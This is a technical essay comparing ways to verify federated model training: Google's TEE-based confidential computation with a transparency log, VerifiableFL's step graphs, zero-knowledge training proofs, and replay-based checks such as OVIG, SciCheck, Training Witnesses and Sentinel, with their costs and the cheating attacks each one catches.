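The root binary runs the Python program in one TEE and hands out parts of the work, such as calculating gradients, to worker binaries in other TEEs. Before sending a worker any data, the root binary checks the worker's attestation report against the hashes in the policy. The allowed graph contains a loop because the program reads recovery information it wrote earlier. VerifiableFL's recorded graph has a separate node for every run of a step, so it cannot contain loops.

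Before a phone uploads anything, it requires proof that the policy and the key service's software both appear in Rekor, a transparency log run by an independent non-profit. Anyone can watch the log for new entries signed with Google's key and read every program that might process a phone's data.

*Confidential Federated Computations* assumes that the log's operator keeps its signing key secure, since someone who stole the key could use it to produce false proofs. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) adds that the surrounding system must ensure that every relevant event is logged. Google's phones enforce this for policies by refusing any that aren't in the log. But the entries only describe which programs may run, not whether or how often they ran.

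### Recovering from a crash in round 206

A training run can take weeks, so the program must be able to resume after a crash without giving the operator extra results. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, releases a noised model every ten rounds, and saves encrypted recovery information after every round. The root TEE fails in the middle of round 206.

The key service's stored state identifies the recovery information that the program saved with its latest release, in round 200. A new copy of the program may resume from what was saved after any round from 200 to 205. Resuming from round 200 repeats five rounds of work, but the operator has seen no results from those rounds. The root TEE does not resume from any earlier point, because that would run round 200 again with fresh noise and release a second version of a model the operator already has.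 The operator could then average the two versions to reduce the noise.

The stored state also limits forks. Suppose the operator starts 50 copies of the program from round 205. Each copy can train to round 210, but it must update the stored state in the same operation that releases its model. After the first copy does this, the other 49 have an outdated state and cannot release anything.

The operator can decide which copy goes first, but it has no basis for choosing because all fifty models are still encrypted. Hospital 2, by contrast, could pick the weakest of fifty noise draws because an exclave lets its operator read them. Google's protection against this lasts only as long as the TEE keeps the noise secret.

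### What Google measured

Daly and colleagues compared the new system with the old one on keyboard models for two languages. For Japanese, both systems used 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round. The old system took 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point during that time, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

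The 3,000 rounds had 19.5 million phone slots in total, so the average participating phone took part 2.3 times in the old system and 1.1 times in the new one. A phone loses less privacy when it takes part fewer times and at longer intervals.

The effect is clearest in the English model, which used 11.8 million uploads. At 6,500 uploads per round, the program can run for about 1,800 rounds before reusing any of them. Over 5,000 rounds, no phone takes part more than three times. In the old system, one phone could have taken part up to eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. For the same privacy guarantee of 0.232 zCDP, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, which is 46% lower than the 9.54 the old system would have needed.

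The live test showed no improvement in accuracy, despite the claim in the paper's abstract. Google gave different models to groups of 3.5 million phones each. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected were about the same with the best new model as with the existing one. The new model did improve privacy, with a loss of 0.215 zCDP compared with 0.641, and its training took three weeks instead of two months.

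A third of the zCDP does not mean a third of the $\epsilon$. A standard conversion for a loss of $\rho$ is

$$\epsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, $\epsilon$ falls from about 8.3 to 4.7, which is still a substantial improvement. Outsiders can now also check the program that is supposed to produce it.

These gains come from collecting the data before training. The access policy makes uploading the data more acceptable but does not improve the model. The comparison doesn't show how much the protected hardware slows training, because the old system did most of its computing on phones. Google has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way and says that much larger models may need GPUs and faster communication between the TEEs.

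### Reading the loop instead of comparing graphs

If the three hospitals used this design, one program could run both rounds:

```
w = w0
for t in 1, 2:
    for k in 1, 2, 3:
        change[k] = add_noise(train(w, data[k]))
    w = w + weighted_mean(change)
release(w)
```

These six lines replace sixteen slots in the expected graph. The edge from D(2,1) to A(1) is now the variable `change[2]`. Hospital 2 cannot skip the noise, because the only line that produces a change also adds noise to it, and nobody can replace the result inside the TEE.

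The code now defines the round structure, so a reviewer who reads the loop once knows that every change receives noise, whether the program runs for two rounds or 3,000. If Google's Japanese run had used the hospitals' round structure with 6,500 phones per round, its expected graph would have had about 39 million slots, and an auditor would have had to fill them all again for the next run. Exceptions are also easier to express in code. Letting each hospital miss one round in ten takes a short condition, while the graph check has to accept 1,021 different shapes.

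The reviewer has to understand every path through the program, including the ones it takes only after a crash. A mistake can also be harder to notice, because a program whose code fails to add noise after a crash still runs exactly as approved, whereas a recorded graph would show the missing step.

Reading the code also doesn't show which data the program receives. An access policy only limits how an upload may be used, whereas an expected graph specifies what must happen to it. Google could therefore leave a million phones out of a training run without breaking any policy. That is compatible with a promise about privacy, since leaving data unused harms nobody's privacy. But the hospitals have also promised one another that every hospital's patients will be included, so their program would have to require three uploads, each signed by a different registered hospital, before starting.

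### How much should one step do?

The designers of such a system can put all the rounds into one program or write a separate one for each small task. Meta's system for collecting statistics from phones, described in *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024), has one small trusted program that never changes. The program only adds up the phones' numbers, drops results below a threshold, and adds noise. To ask new questions, analysts change the query that runs on each phone and the privacy settings, which the phone checks before it responds.

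| Design | What reviewers read for a new task | Trusted code | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's statistics system | the privacy settings | one small program for sums, thresholds and noise | the program, if Meta publishes it, and its hash |
| Google's model training | a new Python program | that program, the key service, the root and worker binaries, and the operating system | all the code, before it runs, but no intermediate results |
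| VerifiableFL | any new step programs and the expected graph | each step's program and the software beneath it, but not the federated learning framework | hashes of every step's inputs and outputs, after the run |

Meta's program needs only one thorough review, but Srinivas and colleagues say their system would be a poor fit for training models, which takes many rounds and large updates. Google's version can run almost any Python program, and someone has to review each one.

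Small steps also make faults easier to locate. If the hospitals' aggregation program has a bug, the auditor can list which models it affected, and the hospitals can replace the aggregation program without reviewing the training program again. If one large program did both jobs, any change would create a new version of the whole program. In Google's system, a phone ties its data to the exact programs in its policy, so a corrected program cannot read data that phones have already uploaded. If Google found a serious bug after collecting 17.8 million uploads, it would have to collect them again, unless the policy already listed another version without the bug.

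Small steps require extra machines and communication, which slowed VerifiableFL, and they leave intermediate results more exposed. Data passed between steps must be encrypted, or the operator can read them. A large step keeps intermediate results inside, but all its code, including the machine learning libraries, then runs where the data are decrypted.

Google makes this choice differently for statistics and for training. Its statistics system splits the work between many TEEs that calculate partial sums and one that merges them and adds the noise, and the access policy lists both kinds. The order of these steps is fairly simple, so the key service can enforce it. The order is more complicated for training, and the Python program controls it instead.

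### When prevention fails

The main advantage of controlling the keys is secrecy, which also reduces the noise needed for privacy. VerifiableFL's software company can read each hospital's change, so every hospital has to add enough noise to protect its own. If $K$ participants each add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the sum has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{K}$. If nobody can see the individual changes, adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ once to the sum can give the same protection. This would reduce the noise in the sum by a factor of 1.7 for three hospitals and 81 for 6,500 phones. Google's operator can still see which uploads the program uses in each round. Daly and colleagues note that hiding this would let them prove a stronger guarantee with the same amount of noise.

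But the guarantee depends on hardware that has often leaked. Attackers who read the keys in the key service's memory can decrypt the uploads. If they can forge attestation reports, they can pose as an approved program and request the keys. Neither attack would show in the log, and the people affected might never find out. Leaks do less harm to VerifiableFL, whose exclaves hold no secret keys, but forged attestation reports would defeat both systems.

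Google's researchers acknowledge the problem. Tandon, in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, lists confidentiality among the properties of TEEs with the footnote "With known attacks on current hardware". Eichner and colleagues say their first version does not defend against physical attacks, side channels or processor flaws, and concede that a malicious data centre operator could exploit such flaws. This limitation is awkward when Google runs the data centre, because the system is supposed to keep Google out.

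One remedy, suggested by Eichner and colleagues, is to split the ledger's work between several TEEs from different manufacturers, so that an attacker would have to break more than one. Another is to stop relying on hardware alone. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a newer system for statistics in which cryptography ensures that Google can obtain only anonymised totals, with TEEs as an additional layer.

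Prevention also makes uploaded data easier to lose. If too many copies of the key service fail at once, every upload becomes unreadable. The keys also expire, so if they last 30 days and the phones upload over six, the program has 24 days left to produce results. The operator supplies the key service's clock and could delay the expiry, so users cannot rely on their data becoming unreadable on schedule. If VerifiableFL's records are lost, the hospitals still have their data and the model, but they can no longer prove how they trained it. However, Google's phones can go offline after uploading without delaying a round, whereas a hospital in VerifiableFL has to be online whenever it is due to train.

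Outsiders can also check different things under the two approaches. Anyone can read Google's policies and programs before training starts, without asking Google for records. A phone checks the log automatically, but with software that Google wrote. Eichner and colleagues point out that few phones have suitable TEEs and that the apps may be proprietary. They therefore publish the checking software's source code but cannot prove that a given app contains it. Hospitals could avoid this weakness by writing their own upload software.

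A regulator who receives a finished model can't use Google's log to tie it to a particular run, because the log only shows which programs could have processed the phones' data. VerifiableFL's records do tie a model to its run, if the participants hand them over. The hospitals could get both kinds of evidence by having the key service sign a record each time it releases a key and having the program sign the hash of each model it releases. The auditor could then check which uploads the program was able to read, and whether hospital 3's was among them.

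## Other evidence that a step was carried out as specified

Each node in the hospitals' graph has so far relied on a hardware signature, so an attacker who can forge attestation reports can fill the graph with false records. The graph would also work with other evidence, as long as the auditor has hashes of each node's inputs and output and a good reason to believe that the stated code produced that output from those inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls this assurance computational integrity. It can come from a mathematical proof, which doesn't require special hardware, or, with a known probability, from repeating a random sample of the work.

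### Proving one training step

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For T(2,1), the public values are the starting model $w_0$, the settings $\theta$, hospital 2's dataset commitment $h_D$ and a commitment $h_\Delta$ to its update. Hospital 2 proves that it knows a dataset $D$, an update $\Delta$ and two random salts $r$ and $r'$ such that

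$$H(r \,\|\, D) = h_D, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{Train}(w_0, D; \theta), \qquad H(r' \,\|\, \Delta) = h_\Delta.$$

A step record supports the same claim about the same hashes, but it relies on a chip's signature. With a proof, hospital 2 has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, whatever hardware it owns.

To build such a proof, the hospital first has to express the training as additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime. Take a model with a single weight $w$, which predicts $wx$ for a patient with measurement $x$ and outcome $y$. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error is

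$$p = w \cdot x, \qquad e = p - y, \qquad g = e \cdot x, \qquad w' = w - \eta \cdot g.$$

With $w = 2$, $x = 3$, $y = 5$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the four equations give $p = 6$, $e = 1$, $g = 3$ and $w' = 1.97$. The proof shows that the hidden $x$ and $y$ satisfy all four. Since the system handles only whole numbers, it represents 1.97 as 197 hundredths, and the proof must also cover the rounding after each multiplication.

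A real network needs millions of these equations for every step, and some common operations, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fit the format badly. Rizzini and colleagues estimate that proving a training step takes about a hundred times as much work as proving a prediction, and cite times of 6 to 22 minutes per step for medium-sized image classifiers. Hospital 1 takes 300 small steps per round, so at that speed it would need 30 to 110 hours to prove one round.

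Speeds vary greatly between systems, however. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, cite a system that proves an update to 10 million parameters in under a second. At that rate, proving the same 300 steps would take less than five minutes. They still consider such methods too slow for training language models.

The auditor no longer has to trust a chip maker, but some trust remains. Groth16, a common proof method, requires someone to generate public parameters for each program in advance, and anyone who keeps the secret numbers used to generate them can prove false statements. The hospitals could generate the parameters jointly, which is safe as long as at least one of them is honest. Someone must also check that the equations implement the agreed algorithm, the same task that allowlist reviewers have.

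### Joining the proofs

Suppose $C_i$ is a commitment to hospital 1's parameters after small step $i$. The proof $\pi_i$ shows that this step turns the parameters in $C_{i-1}$ into those in $C_i$. A verifier checks all 300 proofs and confirms that each starts from the commitment where the previous one ended. Without the second check, the hospital could prove 300 correct but unrelated steps. zkPPFL, one of the surveyed systems, instead links pieces with a small extra proof that one piece's output equals the next piece's input.

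Recursion removes the need to keep all 300 proofs. Each new proof also shows that the previous one, $\pi_{i-1}$, would have passed the verifier's check, so the last proof covers the entire sequence.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies recursion to LoRA, a method that freezes a language model and trains only small matrices added to it. The paper reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per step and a final proof of 4 to 6 MB that takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. At that speed, proving 300 steps would take 84 to 156 minutes. Approximations that make the training easier to prove raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2% to 3%. The reported speed is surprising because even a LoRA update depends on a calculation through all the frozen layers. It would be unwise to plan around that speed until someone has repeated the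 result.

*Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof designed for federated learning that covers each client's local training and the server's weight update. An outsider can use it to check the process from the datasets to the final model without seeing any client's data or intermediate local models. For LeNet, a small image classifier, one round takes about 150 seconds to prove and yields a 70 kB proof. Proving takes about as long as in earlier systems, but the proof is 10 to 15 times smaller. Falafel relies on a trusted auditor to establish that the input data is authentic.

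A proof of the whole run covers the links between rounds. If the hospitals prove each step separately, the auditor still has to compare the links with the expected graph. Like a step record, a proof doesn't show discarded attempts, so the noise step would need a committed seed with proofs too.

### Reading the cost figures

Rizzini and colleagues collected the overheads reported by developers of verifiable systems, but warn that the figures can't be strictly compared because the experiments differ and many measurements are missing. The table gives some of their figures, with approximate model sizes.

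| Evidence | Model | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that an update stays within size limits | LeNet-5 (60,000 parameters) | 17.4 s | 72 ms |
| Proof that an update stays within size limits | ResNet-20 (270,000) | 75.6 s | 286 ms |
| Proof that a local model reaches a stated accuracy | small network for handwritten digits | 82 s | 0.64 s |
| Proof of correct aggregation, 32 clients | ResNet-18 (11 million) | 15 min | 7.5 min |
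| Aggregation inside Intel SGX, up to 40 clients | LeNet (60,000) | 1.2 s | not reported |

The first three rows don't prove that anyone trained as agreed. A hospital could make up an update within the size limits, or reach the required accuracy with a different training method.

Even a single entry can be hard to interpret. For a small network trained on 75 flower measurements, the survey reports 90 seconds of proving but also 90,000 separate proof pieces, so it is unclear how much of the training those 90 seconds cover.

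LeNet is the closest thing to a common benchmark for Falafel and VerifiableFL. Falafel takes about 150 seconds to prove one round of LeNet training, while VerifiableFL reduced LeNet's training throughput by 11%. The ratio between the two overheads is unknown because the machines, datasets and amounts of training per round all differ. For models the size of GPT-2, hardware records are currently much better tested than proofs of full training.

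### Replaying part of the training

A verifier who can't repeat a whole run can repeat a random part of it. The trainer saves copies of the model (checkpoints) at regular intervals, builds a Merkle tree over them and publishes the root. After that, a random draw decides which intervals to check. The trainer hands over the checkpoints at both ends of each chosen interval. The verifier starts from the first checkpoint, trains on the same batches and compares the result with the second.

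The two results will rarely be identical, because GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 1.00 after each addition, because 1.004 rounds to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. The verifier must therefore allow some difference, and a dishonest trainer can try to keep its changes within that allowance.

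Researchers introduced this method in 2021 as proof-of-learning. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) recount in *SciCheck* that later researchers found ways to construct false logs that passed the check and took less computation than honest training. Guo and colleagues rejected proof-of-learning for VerifiableFL partly because of such attacks.

The verifier measures the overall distance between the two models, so it can miss a large change to a single parameter. Suppose rounding in an honest run shifts each of a million parameters by 0.001. The distance is then $0.001 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1$. A trainer who changes one parameter by 0.9 and leaves the rest exact stays within that distance.

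*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an attacker could do within a distance limit of this kind. The attacker tried to change selected predictions that the model had originally got right. With ResNet-152, an image classifier, the attacker succeeded 60% of the time when the verifier compared checkpoints after every step, and 100% of the time when the checkpoints were ten or more steps apart. With the language model Qwen3-4B, the success rate rose from zero for single steps to 100% for intervals of 2,000 steps. Even in an honest run, rounding differences grow over longer intervals, so the verifier has to allow a larger distance.

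### OVIG: comparing gradients

OVIG is meant for a company that pays someone else to train its model. Each member of a committee replays an interval, then calculates two gradients on the same batch, one at the trainer's claimed endpoint and one at the replayed endpoint. The member sorts the entry-by-entry differences between the gradients by size and compares them with limits at many percentiles, including the maximum, so that many small differences can't mask a few large ones. The limits come from honest replays on ten GPU models and include a safety factor of three.

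In tests on language and image models, OVIG detected every instance of four shortcuts within the intervals it checked: leaving out one of ten parts of a batch, reusing an old gradient, using lower precision than agreed, and changing the input data. The attack that had defeated the distance check failed against OVIG at every interval length. Without the safety factor, the limits rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. When Su and colleagues reused limits from one dataset on another, with the safety factor, they rejected at most 1.1% of honest steps.

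In a modelled run of a million training steps, divided into 500 intervals of 2,000, a committee of five checked 25 intervals. The checks added 14.3% to the computation. The run trained 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, and saving only the ends of the intervals reduced storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB.

A deviation in only one interval would escape that audit 95% of the time. To deter such deviations, OVIG requires a deposit that the trainer loses if a check fails. In this example the deposit would have to be about $493, or about $2,436 if the committee checked only five intervals. These figures assume that the trainer wants to maximise its profit, so the deposit might not deter a hospital with a strong enough reason to sabotage a competitor.

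OVIG's log already forms a chain. Each interval starts from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, the first checkpoint must match the agreed initial model, and the last must match the delivered model. In a federated run, the auditor would still have to connect the hospitals' separate chains through the aggregation steps.

The larger obstacle for the hospitals is privacy, because committee members would see patient records during an OVIG audit. OPFL avoids this by replaying the work inside secure multi-party computation, but this requires much more computing power.

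### SciCheck: how many segments are enough?

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for scientists who want to check one another's models. The verifier first trains a reference model, then compares statistics of its gradients with those the other scientist submitted. One of these statistics is the effective signal, the square of the average gradient entry divided by the average squared entry. If someone reverses the signs of a fraction $s$ of the entries, the average shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2s$ while the squares stay the same, so the effective signal falls to

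$$(1-2s)^2$$

of its original value. Reversing 10% of the signs leaves 64% of the signal, and reversing 30% leaves only 16%.

A scientist can stop training early and fill in the rest of the report with slightly altered statistics from earlier steps. None of the statistical detectors did much better than chance at separating these fabricated runs from honest ones, so SciCheck also replays random segments of 50 training steps. As with spot checks on patient records, the probability that $k$ random draws all miss a fabricated fraction $f$ is at most $(1-f)^k$.

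With ten draws and 10% of the run fabricated, the chance that every draw misses the fabricated part is 35%. In the experiments, 31% to 49% of such runs passed the replay check, depending on the type of model. Nearly all of the excess over 35% was due to chance in the draws. One run, however, passed because its sampled segment was genuine for 35 of the 50 steps and the allowance for rounding was large enough to hide the other 15. The verifier needs 29 draws for a 95% chance of catching a run with 10% fabricated.

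Replaying ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the full verification required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. The models had at most about 500,000 parameters.

As described, SciCheck also lacks a check corresponding to the graph's edges. Nothing requires the committed segments to form a continuous run that ends in the submitted model, so a scientist could commit honest segments from one run and submit a model from another. Nguyen and colleagues note that comparing the committed hashes would close this gap.

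### Training Witnesses: replay on the trainer's machine

Liu and Sharma move the replay to the trainer's own computer, so hospital 2's records wouldn't have to leave the hospital. Their system, Witnesses, writes a signed record for every update. Each signed record contains a hash of the data batch, plus hashes of the optimiser's state and of a short sketch of the parameters, both before and after the update. The signed records form a hash chain, and each update must start from the state in which the previous one ended.

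The sketch makes it affordable to record every update. The system multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed, much narrower matrix $Q$ whose columns are perpendicular and have length one:

$$r = \theta Q$$

If $Q$ turns each row of 1,000 weights into ten numbers, the sketch is a hundredth of the size of the weights. When $Q is chosen at random, a dishonest trainer who wants to change the weights without changing the sketch has to alter at least eleven weights in any row they change. Liu and Sharma optimised a model with 100 million parameters to evade the sketch, and the sketch still exposed every meaningful change to the model's behaviour.

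After recording an update, the system randomly chooses whether to replay it, and in the main experiments it replayed about 1% of updates. For a language model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This is by far the largest model trained in full with any of the sampling methods.

The replay probability would have to be higher for a short run. Hospital 1 takes 300 small steps in a round, so at a replay probability of 1%, the system has a 4.9% chance of replaying none of them. At 5%, that chance falls to about one in five million, but a single false update would still go undetected 95% of the time.

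A trainer could also restart the run whenever the random draw selects a false update for replay. Liu and Sharma therefore let a verifier register only one attempt for each run number and treat an abandoned attempt as a failure. They add that cheating would take about 100 full training runs on average, because each update has a 1% chance of being replayed. This is wrong when only a few updates are false, since a single false update escapes replay in 99 of 100 runs. The expected number of attempts reaches 100 only with about 458 false updates.

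The scheme also requires strong trust in a program on the trainer's machine, which signs the records and draws the replays. The practical version protects the program's keys only by scrambling its code to stop the trainer from extracting or altering them. If hospital 2 extracted or altered the keys, it could sign whatever it liked. An exclave avoids this risk by keeping its signing key in a separate processor. A cryptographic proof of the program's execution could replace the scrambled program. Liu and Sharma assume such a proof in their theoretical analysis, but they measured speed using the scrambled version.

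Witnesses also stores hashes of short stretches of training text, so that anyone can check whether a particular passage was in the data. A developer can use this to show that it didn't train on a test, but an outsider could also guess a sentence from a patient's file and find out whether a hospital had used it.

### Sentinel: a trace from inside the step

A step record covers five passes over the data with one list of inputs and one list of outputs. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a system that records what the program does between input and output. Sentinel adds instructions to the training program that send reports to a recorder in ARM TrustZone, a protected part of the processor. The training runs outside TrustZone.

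The recorder keeps two kinds of evidence. The first is the control flow, meaning which parts of the program ran and in what order. For one batch, a simplified trace could look like this:

```
load batch
forward pass      -> prediction
compute loss      -> loss
backward pass     -> gradient
optimiser step    -> weights change
return to start
```

The second kind concerns critical variables. The learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset must stay fixed during training. The weights, gradients and loss may change, but only through the expected operations. After each round, the recorder signs a hash of the trace, the variables, the update and a fresh challenge from the server:

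$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk,\; H(\mathit{CF}, \mathit{CV}, \Delta, \mathit{ch}))$$

The server compares the trace with the paths that the approved program can take. If hospital 1 makes one pass instead of five, the loop appears in the trace 60 times instead of 300. If malware diverts the program to a different optimiser, the trace contains a jump to the wrong place. VerifiableFL could miss that attack because its code measurements are static.

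Sentinel's graph describes the program inside one node of the hospitals' graph, so it can't show whether the software company left out hospital 3 or whether hospital 2 skipped a separate noise program. An auditor still needs the hospitals' graph to check where the update went. Sentinel also assumes the server is honest.

It also assumes a weaker attacker than VerifiableFL does. Zhang and colleagues consider malware that exploits software flaws on a client's device. They trust the privileged code that manages access to memory, but a dishonest hospital normally controls that code on its own machines.

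In simulations with 100 clients, Sentinel reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to zero, while with FLTrust it ranged from 0.1% to 49.5%. The attacks hijacked the optimiser or replaced an update while the program was running, and the recorder is designed to detect such changes. The experiments don't cover attacks in which a client mislabels records before loading them.

On a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, recording made training 8.7% to 20.0% slower and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server needed less than 7 milliseconds to check a trace. For MobileNetV3-small, an image classifier with under 3 million parameters, the trace grew in proportion to the number of images and reached 119 kB for 256. At that rate, hospital 1's five passes over 600 examples would produce about 1.4 MB per round, while a step record stays the same size. Rizzini and colleagues list Sentinel's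 overhead as 1.5 seconds alongside a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, but that figure matches the extra time for one pass over 128 images on the Raspberry Pi.

### Choosing evidence for each node

The hospitals could combine these methods, since the edges depend only on matching hashes. If they distrust the hardware and their model is as small as LeNet, Falafel looks like the best alternative, because it keeps the patients' records private and covers the server. For a larger model, they could use hardware records for training and a cryptographic proof for aggregation, since aggregation involves far less arithmetic than training. Both kinds of evidence would have to refer to the same hash of each update. This takes some planning, because many proof systems use special hash functions that need fewer equations than SHA-256.

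| Method | What the auditor must trust | Reported cost | Largest model shown | Deviations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiableFL | the hardware maker and the code reviewers | less than 12% lower throughput | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | unapproved code, changed data, missing or misplaced steps |
| Falafel | the cryptography, and an auditor for the input data | about 150 s of proving per round | LeNet | incorrect local training or weight update |
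| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | the cryptography | 16.8–31.2 s of proving per step | language models with LoRA matrices of rank 16 | incorrect updates, undeclared data |
| OVIG | a majority of the committee, and the deposit as a deterrent | 14.3% more computation | Qwen3-4B, training 24.9 million parameters | deviations with visible effects on gradients, in sampled intervals |
| SciCheck | the verifying scientist | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining | about 500,000 parameters | fabricated or altered segments, if sampled |
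| Training Witnesses | a scrambled program on the trainer's machine | up to 1.19 times the training time | 2.02 billion parameters | false updates and undeclared data, if frequent enough |
| Sentinel | TrustZone, the code that controls memory, and the server | 8.7–20.0% longer training | MobileNetV3-small | hijacked code and altered variables during local training |
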